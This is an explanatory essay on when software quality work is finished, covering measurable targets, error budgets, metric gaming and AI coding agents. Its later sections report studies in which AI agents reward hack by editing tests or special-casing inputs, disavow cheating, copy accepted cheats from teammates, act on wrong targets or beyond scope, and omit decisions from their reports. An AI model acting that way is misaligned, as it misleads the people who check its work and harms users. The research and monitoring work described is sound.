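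Work on speed, security and maintainability is hard to finish partly because these qualities come in degrees. A download that takes four seconds could always be cut to three. Improving one quality can also make another worse. If a shop prepares every customer's order file overnight, downloads get faster, but the files leave out that day's orders and the server holds thousands of extra copies of people's addresses.

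Quality attributes also tend to belong to the whole system. The export may work well by itself but slow down the checkout because both use the same database. These attributes have to hold after delivery, too. A file that takes two seconds to export in the shop's first year may take twenty once customers have ten years of orders.

### What counts as a quality attribute?

Engineers often call requirements for speed, security and maintainability *non-functional*, but they disagree about what the term means. Glinz (2007), in *On Non-Functional Requirements*, compared 13 entries from books, standards and websites. They differed on whether constraints count as non-functional requirements and whether such requirements always apply to the whole system. Two of the standards didn't define the term at all.

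The wording of a requirement can also change its category. "Prevent any unauthorised access to customer data" is non-functional by all the definitions. "Give access only to users who enter a valid name and password" describes a function, though it serves the same purpose. Glinz therefore classifies a requirement by the concern behind it, so the password rule is still a security requirement.

The wording matters more for checking the work. Engineers can test a specific behaviour and measure a number, but they have to rely on people's judgement or indirect measures to check a general aim such as "secure". The shop can make security easier to check by adopting the password rule, but the rule is narrower than the aim because it doesn't protect against stolen passwords.

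The current international list of quality characteristics is in ISO/IEC 25010:2023, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024). The nine characteristics are functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability (formerly usability), reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. The list is useful for finding needs that everyone forgot to mention, but each project has to decide how much of each characteristic it wants.

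Mylopoulos, Chung and Nixon (1992) treated non-functional requirements as goals that designers *satisfice*, Herbert Simon's word for settling for something good enough. Each design choice counts for or against several goals. Preparing files overnight, for instance, helps speed but harms security. The designers then judge whether each goal is met well enough. Li, Horkoff and colleagues, including Mylopoulos, later proposed a modelling language (2014) in which one requirement can set how well the system must fulfil another. For example, "within five seconds, 95% of the time" could be a requirement about "the customer receives a file".

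### Turning "fast" into a number

In *A Risk-Based, Value-Oriented Approach to Quality Requirements*, Glinz (2008) turns "the response time must be fast" into "less than 0.5 seconds in 98 percent of all user input actions". Without a number, developers may deliver less than the client expected or spend money on speed that nobody needs. The client and developers may also disagree about whether the work is finished, with no way to settle it.

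Gilb (2005), in *How to Quantify Quality*, gives a template for writing such requirements. Here is a version for the download button, with invented numbers:

| Part | Meaning | For the download |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | What to measure, and in what units | Seconds from pressing the button until the browser has the complete file |
| Meter | How to measure it | Code in the web page times every download |
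| Past | The level so far | Last January, 95% of downloads finished within 14 seconds |
| Fail | The level that is unacceptable | More than 5% of downloads take over ten seconds |
| Goal | The level to reach | 95% of downloads finish within five seconds |
| Qualifiers | When the levels apply | Accounts with up to 500 orders, up to 200 customers downloading at once, each week in January |

The scale has to state when timing stops. In an example from Modern Analyst's *Specifying Quality Requirements With Planguage*, a developer times a report until it starts to appear, while the user waits for the complete report. Both could measure correctly and still disagree about whether the software is fast enough.

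An average would be a poor goal. Suppose 19 downloads take one second each and another takes a minute. The average is under four seconds, but one customer has probably given up. These downloads would also meet the goal in the table, because 19 out of 20 is 95%. Google's *Service Level Objectives* suggests setting several levels, so the shop could also require 99% of downloads to finish within 15 seconds.

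Even then, the slowest downloads may always belong to the same few customers. The qualifiers also exclude the café with 3,500 orders, which needs its own target. The owner should choose these numbers, because they affect costs and customers, but needs a programmer's advice about what is feasible. Google recommends starting with what users care about instead of what is easy to measure. It also warns against simply adopting current performance as the target, because that can commit a team to a level that takes heroic effort to maintain.

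Gilb holds that every quality can be expressed in numbers, but Glinz doubts that this is always worth the cost. Putting numbers on "user friendly" under an older version of the ISO standard meant setting 28 values. For a website where customers track orders, those values would still omit the share of attempts that fail. Choosing only a few of the measures can be worse than choosing none, because developers may neglect everything else.

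Some survey evidence fits Glinz's view. Méndez Fernández and colleagues showed practitioners a list of 21 problems that included unclear or unmeasurable non-functional requirements. This problem wasn't among the ten most often named, and fewer than one organisation in five put it among its five worst. Perhaps most teams manage without exact numbers, or perhaps slow or insecure software causes trouble only after the project has ended.

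Gilb recommends separating quantifying from measuring, which resolves part of the disagreement. A number can make a wish clearer even if nobody measures the result. A completion condition also requires measurement, which brings the cost that Glinz worries about.

### Error budgets

The download may meet its target on delivery day but be slow a year later. Companies that run online services therefore set *service-level objectives*, which are targets for something they keep measuring, such as speed or the share of requests that succeed.

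Suppose the shop wants the download to be available 99.9% of the time over 30 days. Thirty days have 43,200 minutes, so the download can be unavailable for 0.1% of them, or about 43 minutes. This allowance is the *error budget*. A half-hour outage would leave about 13 minutes. A target of 99.99% would allow about four minutes.

Services can count failed requests instead of minutes. In an example from Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a service with a 99.9% target receives 3 million requests in four weeks, so up to 3,000 can fail. The method works less well when there are few requests. If the shop's customers make 600 downloads a month, a single failure is enough to miss the target.

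The error budget helps a team decide when to stop working on reliability. While some of it remains, they can release new features and accept the risk that one will break something. Once they have used it up, they can hold back releases and fix the causes of the failures. Google's *Embracing Risk* treats an availability target as both a minimum and a maximum, because effort spent greatly exceeding it could have gone into something else.

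Google illustrates this with a service that earns $1 million. Raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would make it available for another 0.09% of the time, which is worth about $900 if every request has equal value. If the improvement costs more than that, it isn't worth making. Customers may not notice the difference, because their own phones and internet connections fail more often than the service.

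An availability target leaves out a lot. If Ben's file contains Ana's home address, the download still counts as a success. Google compares a fault that stops profile pictures from loading with one that shows a user's private contacts to another user. In the second case, shutting down the whole service would be right, even though that uses up the budget. Counting minutes of downtime also treats an outage on an August night the same as one on the afternoon before a tax deadline. The result also depends on where the team measures, because a server's log has no record of requests that never reached it.

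According to Google, the target should belong to someone with the authority to trade new features against reliability, who in a large company is usually a product manager. Everyone in the organisation with a stake in the service should approve the target, and the engineers responsible for meeting it should agree that they can. Customers take no part in this, though their satisfaction is supposed to guide the process.

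### How well do AI agents make software faster?

Work on speed is convenient to delegate because an agent can measure its own progress. But telling it to make the export "as fast as possible" doesn't set a stopping point. Benchmark designers have dealt with this by comparing agents with human experts.

In *GSO* (2025), Shetty, Jain and colleagues collected 102 cases where an expert had made software faster, drawn from 10 codebases. An agent succeeded if its version still worked and achieved at least 95% of the expert's improvement. The leading agents of the time succeeded in fewer than 5% of cases, though later models have done much better. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) scores agents by how much of the expert's speed-up they achieve, with no pass mark. Across 498 tasks, they averaged less than 15%.

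The 95% threshold in *GSO* is a choice, and a lower one would have produced more successes. The expert's result also only marks where one person stopped, possibly for reasons unrelated to the code. An agent working on the shop's export has no expert's version to match, so the owner has to set a numerical target.

Someone also has to measure the result. *Merged, Not Measured* found that projects sometimes merge changes that don't deliver the promised speed-up. A speed test before and after each change would probably catch most of these.

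### When is software secure enough?

A threshold works well for latency, the time a user waits for a response, because every download produces a measurement. Security, however, depends partly on having no undiscovered flaws.

Suppose the link to each file contains the customer's account number, and anyone who changes the number gets somebody else's orders. A tester who thinks of this can check it in a minute, but if nobody thinks of it, every test may pass with the flaw still there.

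Putting a number on security doesn't solve the problem. Glinz's example is a requirement that an unauthorised person have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching customer data. The team could make a million random attempts to break in, see them all fail, and still learn little about the account-number trick. Attackers don't choose their attempts at random, and once one finds the trick, it will work almost every time.

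Teams therefore finish security work by setting conditions on known threats or on effort. The shop could require a scan for common flaws, two days of review by an outside expert, and repairs within a week of any serious report. A proof can rule out some kinds of flaw, as Claude's proofs did for certain crashes. Each of these measures can be finished or scheduled, though they don't show that the shop is secure.

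AI-written code that works has often been insecure. In *BaxBench* (2025), Vero, Mündler and colleagues had models write the server side of web applications in 392 tasks, then attacked the programs that passed the functional tests. On average, they broke into about half of each model's working programs. Since they could only try attacks they knew about, the real share of insecure programs may have been higher.

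*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested agents on 200 feature requests from real projects. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of them, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure, so about five in six of the working solutions had a security flaw. The researchers chose requests where human programmers had previously introduced a flaw, so the rate of flaws in ordinary work should be lower. Both studies tested models that are now well over a year old, but their results are still a good reason not to accept a passing test suite as evidence of security.

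### When is code easy enough to change?

Maintainability depends on future events. The Bureau of Indian Standards document defines it as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify the product. The owner can't judge this by trying the export button, because well-organized code and tangled code may produce the same file.

A direct measurement can cost more than the work itself. Glinz shows this for portability, the ease of moving software to another platform. A natural measure is

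$$1 - \frac{E_{\text{port}}}{E_{\text{new}}}$$

where $E_{\text{port}}$ is the effort of moving the system and $E_{\text{new}}$ is the effort of writing it again from scratch. A score of 0.8 would mean that moving it takes a fifth of the effort of rewriting it. But to calculate the score, a team would have to do both.

Teams usually rely on indirect measures of maintainability, such as repeated code or warnings from style-checking tools. The shop could instead ask a programmer who has never seen the export to add a column, and accept the code if this takes less than two hours. This trial wouldn't cover changes nobody expects. Agents could run such trials much faster, attempting twenty likely changes in an afternoon, which would be a fair test if agents are also going to maintain the code.

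In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg, Hewett and colleagues ran a trial of this kind with 151 participants, mostly professional developers. Some used an AI assistant to add a feature to a web application, and others added it without one. Different developers then extended the code without AI. Whether the original feature was written with AI made no significant difference to how long this took or to the quality of the resulting code. This is reassuring about a person using an assistant for one feature, but the trial didn't test agents that work alone for months.

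*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that hadn't. The adopters produced code faster at first, but this advantage faded. Warnings from code-checking tools rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 40%, and these increases lasted. The analysis linked them to slower development later.

These results are compatible because small problems that hardly affect the next change can add up over hundreds of changes. Project maintainers reject some AI-written changes for poor code quality, but they don't catch everything. A limit on new warnings would be easy to enforce, though an agent could meet it and still write confusing code.

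### Is a threshold an honest place to stop?

These end points are all somewhat arbitrary. A third day of security review, for example, might find the worst flaw. But the work has to stop somewhere, and a threshold or budget is an honest stopping point if everyone concerned knows it is a choice.

Here are four the shop could use:

| Attribute | End point | What it leaves out | Who should choose it |
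|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 95% of January downloads finish within five seconds | The slowest 5%, and very large accounts | The owner, after asking customers |
| Availability | The download works 99.9% of the time over 30 days | Whether the file is correct, and when failures happen | The owner, with the programmers' agreement |
| Security | No serious flaw remains open after two days of outside review | Flaws the reviewer missed, and later attacks | The owner, within the law and with expert advice |
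| Maintainability | A new programmer can add a column in two hours | Changes nobody expected | The owner and whoever will maintain the code |

A budget alone can define when a task is finished. An agent can certainly finish "Spend two hours making the download faster, then report how fast it is", and the owner can decide afterwards whether to allow more time. The agent's report should give the speed it reached, because using up the two hours doesn't guarantee a fast download.

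It is harder to make sure everyone concerned knows about the choice. The shop can publish its targets, but people also form expectations from experience. Google found that users relied too heavily on Chubby, an internal service, because it almost never failed, so the company began taking it offline on purpose.

Customers can notice a slow download and complain or shop elsewhere, but Ana can't see that the security review lasted two days instead of three, and she may never learn that a stranger has her address. The owner saves the cost of the third day, while Ana bears much of the risk. This is a good reason for the law to set some minimum for security, and for the owner to be more cautious about security than about speed.

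## What happens when people or AI systems are judged by the measure of completion?

A team can use a target such as "95% of downloads finish within five seconds" to decide when to stop. A manager may also use it to judge the team, or an automated system may use it to accept an AI agent's work. This creates an opportunity for *gaming*, which means improving a measure of the work without improving the work itself. For instance, the online shop's programmers could meet the speed target by leaving cancelled items out of the file.

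### Story points and velocity

Many Scrum teams estimate the size of a job in *story points*, which have no fixed value and show only how a team's jobs compare with one another. Mountain Goat Software explains that one team may rate two items at 5 and 10 points while another rates similar items at 3 and 6. A team's *velocity* is the number of points it finishes in a Sprint. If the shop has 120 points of pending work and its team usually finishes 40 a Sprint, the owner can expect to wait about three Sprints.

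Velocity suits this kind of forecast, but managers also use it as a score. AgileConnection's *The Veracity about Velocity* reports that 38% of respondents to an annual industry survey used it as a measure of success in 2019, and 45% in 2021. A writer for TechBeacon recalls senior managers at the software company Socialtext asking a team that averaged 40 points to reach 45, which then became the norm. The easiest way for a team to meet such a target is to inflate its estimates, for example by counting an eight-point job as nine.

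Inflation also makes the forecast less accurate. Suppose the shop's team starts rating new jobs 50% higher, and so reports 60 points a Sprint for the same work. The 120 points of older jobs now look like two Sprints of work but will still take three.

A team can inflate its estimates without being dishonest. Agile Otter's *Q and A on velocity, Part VIII* (2018) describes a team whose work turns out to be bigger than estimated, so it estimates higher next time to get credit for what it does. Scrum Inc., a consultancy, says it rarely sees the same item go from 3 points to 5. It more often sees a team add a quality check to an item and add points for the extra effort, though the output is the same.

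These accounts are anecdotes from practitioners. They are plausible and broadly agree, but none measures how common inflation is. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) includes a more specific case, citing a 1989 newspaper report about a South Carolina teacher who gave her students answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

### Coverage as a target

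Coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run, is also easy to raise. A test can run the order export without checking the file it produces. Such a test passes unless the program crashes, and it adds as much coverage as one that checks every total.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined how well coverage predicts whether tests find faults. They built test suites by randomly selecting from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs. For each program, they made 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, for a total of 31,000 suites across the five programs.

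They then made thousands of faulty copies of each program, called *mutants*, by changing a constant, reversing a condition or making some other small edit. A suite detects a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The researchers scored each suite by the share of all mutants it detected and by the share it detected among mutants in code that it ran. The second score measures how thoroughly the tests check the code they run.

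Suites with higher coverage detected more mutants. The correlation with the first score was between 0.79 and 0.95, on a scale where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. But suites with higher coverage also contain more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell, typically to a low or moderate level. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 on the first score, which is still useful. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted no better than simple ones.

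In HSQLDB, a database program, the correlation with the second score was negative (−0.35) even before the researchers allowed for size. The suites with high coverage included tests that ran a lot of code but detected few of the mutants in it. Teamscale's *What does Code Coverage Really Mean?* reports a similar problem with tests that exercise a whole application. The weakest of these suites had a 71.5% chance of missing a bug, although tests of small pieces of code mostly checked the code they ran.

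Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that low coverage can reveal neglected code but that a fixed coverage figure is a poor target for quality. The programmers in their study weren't writing tests to reach such a target, so the study doesn't show them gaming one.

Holmes later criticised the method with Chen, Gopinath and other colleagues in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (2020). They point out that programmers don't choose tests at random or set out to write exactly 100 of them. Coverage and the number of tests also rise together so closely that holding one fixed is bound to weaken the other's correlation with fault detection.

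One study used 231 real faults and built test suites by adding existing tests one at a time, keeping a test only if it increased coverage. These suites found faults more often than random suites of the same size. The best method was to choose tests by coverage until no remaining test increased it, and then choose those that detected new mutants. So coverage is a good guide to which test to add next.

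Another of their results supports the warning about targets. When they cut a suite down to the tests needed to keep its coverage unchanged, it lost much of its ability to find faults. A team could therefore delete useful tests without changing its coverage figure. When they instead cut suites down to the tests needed to detect the same mutants, the suites mostly still found the faults.

### A model of divided effort

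Holmstrom and Milgrom give a general explanation of why rewarding a measure can backfire. When an employer can measure only some parts of a job, rewarding those parts makes people work harder but also draws their attention away from the rest. Austin's *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (1996) applies this idea to management. According to Code Arcana's *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (2018), Austin's model has a customer who wants a certain mix of two kinds of work, a boss who sets the rewards, and a worker who divides her time between the two kinds.

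Here is a small model in the same spirit, with invented numbers. A programmer writing tests for the export spends $m$ hours making the tests run more code and $u$ hours working out what the file should contain and checking for it. The coverage figure measures the first kind of work, but nobody measures the second. Neither is worth anything without the other, so the value to the shop is $V = m \times u$.

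With no bonus, she spends four hours on each, because she wants to do a good job and knows what the shop needs. Now the owner pays her $b$ for each measured hour. She chooses $m$ and $u$ to make this as large as possible:

$$bm - \tfrac{1}{3}\left(x^2 + xy + y^2\right), \quad \text{where } x = m - 4 \text{ and } y = u - 4$$

The part in brackets is the strain of departing from her preferred day. The $xy$ term means that extra hours on one kind of work make the other more tiring. Setting both derivatives to zero gives $m = 4 + 2b$ and $u = 4 - b$, up to a bonus of 4:

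| Bonus ($b$) | Measured hours ($m$) | Unmeasured hours ($u$) | Total hours | Value ($m \times u$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

A small bonus helps, because she works longer and still does most of the checking. As the bonus grows further, the measure keeps improving while the value falls. With a bonus of 4, she works a 12-hour day and produces tests that check nothing. If we subtract the strain on her, $b^2$, from the value, even a bonus of 2 is worse than none (12 compared with 16).

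The best bonus depends on how easily a worker can move time from measured to unmeasured work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, hours are completely interchangeable, so any bonus for the measured work leads her to stop doing the unmeasured work. If the unmeasured work is essential, a fixed wage is then best. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common. The homeowner can't measure attention to detail, and the builder would save time by giving less of it.

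The model also relies on the programmer knowing what the customer wants. Code Arcana's reviewer considers this Austin's critical assumption, because many companies leave that knowledge to product managers. A programmer who has never heard of the accountants may check the wrong things even on a fixed wage.

### AI agents that satisfy the check

AI researchers usually call gaming *reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI. If an agent responds to its evaluation and the evaluation covers only some of the qualities that matter, the agent will put too little effort into the rest.

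They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, ten tools give at least 55 things to check (ten tools and 45 pairs), and twenty give at least 210. A developer who writes five checks per tool could cover 50 of the 55, but only 100 of the 210. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since a single check that the customer received the right file can cover many interactions. The model predicts the direction of the distortion but doesn't show that it will be large.

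In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents pass tests by violating their instructions. They altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the instructions, and told agents to follow the instructions. An agent could then pass only by violating them, for example by changing the tests or writing code that gave special answers for the tests' inputs.

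When the researchers changed one expected answer per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from large software projects but only 2.9% of short programming puzzles. Results also depended heavily on what agents were told and allowed to do. These figures are for tasks where the tests contradict each other:

| Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions (GPT-5, puzzles) | 92% | 1% |
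| Stricter instructions (GPT-5, large projects) | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and call for a person (GPT-5, large projects) | 54% | 9% |
| The same option (o3, large projects) | 49% | 12% |
| Several attempts with feedback (average of all models, large projects) | 33% | 38% |

The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. All these models are now more than a year old, and the rates come from tasks that no agent could pass honestly, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. But OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks showed that such tasks also arise by accident.

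Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this behaviour. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited flaws in how their tasks were scored, although they showed awareness that users wouldn't want this and disavowed cheating when asked. Instructions against cheating can also fail. In one set of results in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the cheating rate was 80% with the original instructions and 95% when the instructions asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports that in a more recent METR study, an Anthropic agent used a workaround after being told not to.

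### Cheating that spreads

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. Most used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each problem came from *ImpossibleBench* and had one faulty test. The instructions forbade cheating and let agents stop and explain the fault.

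Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round, where an automatic system labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted" there, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the effect came from the acceptance rule. In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests was accepted. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record but not the sentence.

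Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. The record also shows agents a method that works, which is compatible with Vaid's explanation and would explain why many agents copied cheats that had been rejected.

Agents also carried the habit of cheating to a new problem. In the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated again after seeing a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so starting a new conversation removed most of the difference.

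These results may not apply to every model or team. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and an honest agent could never pass all the tests. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Five other commercial models copied cheats, some much less often than others.

### What carries over from people to AI?

The programmer in the model responds to money, and a real programmer may also care about promotion or reputation. Developers train AI models by rewarding outputs that score well, which can teach a habit of satisfying checks. But the models in Vaid's experiments had finished training, so cheating brought them no reward. They were responding to the wording of their instructions and to examples. An owner who pays no bonuses may still find that an agent games the checks, and can sometimes reduce this by changing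 a sentence in the instructions.

Gaming can also spread faster among agents than among people. A Scrum team gets one velocity figure per Sprint, so inflation takes weeks to develop. In Vaid's agent teams, cheating spread from one round to the next, with at most 20 actions per agent in each round.

**Hidden tests** work like unseen exams. The teacher in South Carolina could pass on the answers because she had them. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, although agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Part of the drop in cheating was unavoidable, because an agent can't aim for a wrong answer it can't see. Hiding tests also doesn't make an agent do work that the tests don't measure, as the incomplete libraries in *Building to the Test* show. A compromise, letting agents read the tests but not change them, preserved honest performance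 but left other ways to cheat.

Several measures help if they cover different parts of the job. Mutants expose the empty test for the export, because a test that never looks at the file still passes when the totals change. Chen and colleagues found that coverage followed by mutants worked better than either alone, but they studied how to choose tests, not how people or agents respond to targets. The idea that the combination resists gaming is therefore a guess, but a reasonable one, because in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory rewarding one part of a job is safer when the employer can measure the others.

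Review catches a lot of gaming by both people and AI systems. A colleague who reads a test can see that it checks nothing. AI monitors in *ImpossibleBench* detected 86–89% of cheating on puzzles, but only 42–65% on large projects. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Rejected code may also have to be deleted from the shared record, though nobody has tested whether that works. Warnings from honest agents also helped if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, but 82% did when it was already marked as accepted.

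**Not rewarding the measure** draws on Austin's distinction between motivational and informational measurement. In *The Intended Uses of Performance Measurement in Organizations*, an extract published by InformIT, Austin describes motivational measurement as meant to change what people do, and informational measurement as meant to help managers understand the work without changing behaviour. A team that uses velocity only for its own forecasts is using it informationally. According to Code Arcana, Austin doubts that measurement can stay informational once people know they are being measured.

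An owner can't put an agent on a fixed wage or undo its training. The closest equivalent is to stop treating a pass as the only acceptable result. Vaid's experiment with the acceptance sentence suggests that this matters, and in *ImpossibleBench* the option to call for a person produced some of the largest reductions in cheating. The shop's owner could tell the agent that explaining a conflict between the request and the tests counts as finishing the job.

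## What do AI agents do when their instructions are incomplete?

An agent can point out a conflict between a request and its tests, but a gap in the request is harder to notice because the agent can write working code without finding it. For example, if nobody has said which time zone determines the year of an order, the online shop's export will still assign a year to every order.

The agent has four options:

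- Infer the answer from context. If the shop's invoices already use each customer's local time, the export can do the same.
- Ask the owner.
- Choose a default and say so. The agent uses local time and reports that the request left this open, and that Chicago time would move some New Year orders into a different year.
- Guess silently. The agent uses the server's clock, which runs on Chicago time, and reports that the button works.

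An agent can safely infer what an instruction leaves out only when the context makes it clear. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, which is a property of language, from underspecification, which also depends on what the agent can find out. A request for yearly files can be clear if a shop's invoices are dated but underspecified if they aren't. In another of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request and the agent pays the user's overdue tickets, though the user might have wanted to reject the request or just hear about it.

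### How often do agents guess?

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes UnderSpecBench, a benchmark with 69 families of operations tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. Each family has 32 versions of the request, which vary in how clearly they describe the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether a mistake would spread to a shared or live system. The software and the correct action stay the same across versions. The agents worked without asking for approval of each step, and a script compared the system before and after.

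The researchers tested three models in three *harnesses*, the programs that run a model and give it tools:

| Harness and model | Did only the right thing | Acted on a wrong target | Exceeded the scope | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 1.7% |
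| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 31.8% |

The agents made both mistakes in some runs and at least one in 27.0–46.3% of all runs, or 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. DeepSeek-v4 has the highest rates of both success and error because it acted in 83% of its runs.

Vague targets reduced correctness the most. When the request named a unique target, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were entirely correct. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one" when several things were old, only 8.6% were. Agents acted about as often when the possible harm was greater, in 64.0% of runs on shared or live systems and 65.5% of runs on contained ones.

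These figures aren't estimates of how often agents cause accidents at work, because all but one of the 32 versions were deliberately vaguer or riskier than the baseline, and the models were small or are no longer new. The comparison between harnesses will probably stay valid longer. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, and Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask.

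### Which questions are worth asking?

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from software issues in SWE-bench Verified and let various models ask questions before an agent started work. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full issue. One of the questioners was CLARITI, a small model that the researchers had trained for this job. These are the results on 250 issues:

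| Who asked | Questions per issue | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI solved only three more issues than GPT-5, effectively a tie, but it asked 41% fewer questions. Its training rewarded questions that were specific, answerable by a user, and not already answered in the issue, and that sought the kinds of information most closely linked to success, such as error messages. Without the reward for answerable questions, the agent solved only 24.4% of issues, barely more than when it asked no questions.

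A question is answerable if it is about something the user can see or already knows. The shop owner can say whether an order from Lisbon at ten past midnight on 1 January belongs to the old year or the new one, though she probably can't say which timestamp field the export should read.

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made 2,250 ambiguous programming tasks by removing the goal or a constraint, or by replacing a precise term with a vague one. They tested eleven agents, all instructed in ways that encouraged them to ask questions. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing constraints and needed about 1.5 rounds of questions for each. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and needed 2.4. GPT5-Coder tended to put all its questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder would ask about one detail, wait for the answer, and only then ask about another.

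Without clarification, GPT-4o solved 8.9% of the ambiguous tasks, compared with 89.0% of the clarified ones. It did worst with vague terms (6.7%), followed by missing goals (9.8%) and missing constraints (10.4%). These are 11, 16 and 17 problems out of 164, so the order could be due to chance for this model, although Li and colleagues report that vague terms were also hardest for most of the other models.

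A more selective method is to ask only when the answer would change the program. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, do this in several steps:

1. A model lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers.
2. It drops any question that is irrelevant or that the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second.
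4. It runs all six on the same inputs, at least seven of them. If at least two of the three programs in each group agree on an output, and the groups' outputs differ, the question qualifies.
5. It asks up to five qualifying questions, dropping any that earlier answers have settled.

The time zone question would qualify if one of the inputs was an order placed near midnight on New Year's Eve, but a question about how to name a variable wouldn't.

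On a benchmark that lists the key questions for each task, GPT-5.5 asked 15% of them by itself and 37% with CONTRA. Yet the share of its programs that passed the tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. Perhaps GPT-5.5 had usually guessed what the tests expected, so the answers to most of the extra questions confirmed what it would have done anyway. The gain was far larger in *ClarEval*, where GPT-4o was missing information that it could rarely guess.

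### Agreement can be misleading

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) found that an agent often can't detect an unclear request by writing the program several times and checking whether the versions behave differently. The researchers had three models write ten programs for each task. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, all ten programs behaved the same way and were wrong for 10–11% of the original tasks. After the researchers made the descriptions ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, this rose to 23–55%.

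One original task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned the largest number, but passing the tests required the largest whole number. Similarly, ten versions of the shop's export might all use the server's clock because that takes the least code.

Taking more samples helps only a little. If a model chooses some other reading with probability $\epsilon$ each time, the chance that this reading never appears in $k$ attempts is

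$$(1-\epsilon)^k$$

A reading that the model produces 26% of the time still has a 5% chance of not appearing in ten attempts. For a reading it produces 1% of the time, it takes about 300 attempts to bring that chance down to 5%. More attempts don't help if the model never produces the reading the owner intended.

Some existing tools ask a question only when the samples disagree. In a simulation of this approach with GPT-4.1-mini, asking questions raised the success rate on ambiguous MBPP tasks from 36.4% to 51.3%, still about 25 points below the rate on the original descriptions. For 23% of the tasks, the model returned a wrong program without asking a question. CONTRA avoids part of this problem because it makes the model write programs for both answers to a question, but the model still has to generate the question.

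### Choosing a default and saying so

An agent that reports its choices lets the owner correct them without answering questions first. Fang and colleagues built a plugin for Claude Code that reviews finished work and lists the decisions the request left open. They tried it on 40 small changes to real Python projects. Only 4.3% of the decisions reported without the plugin came with a statement of what the request hadn't specified, compared with 59.7% with the plugin. The agent's own report left out 44% of the 262 decisions the plugin found.

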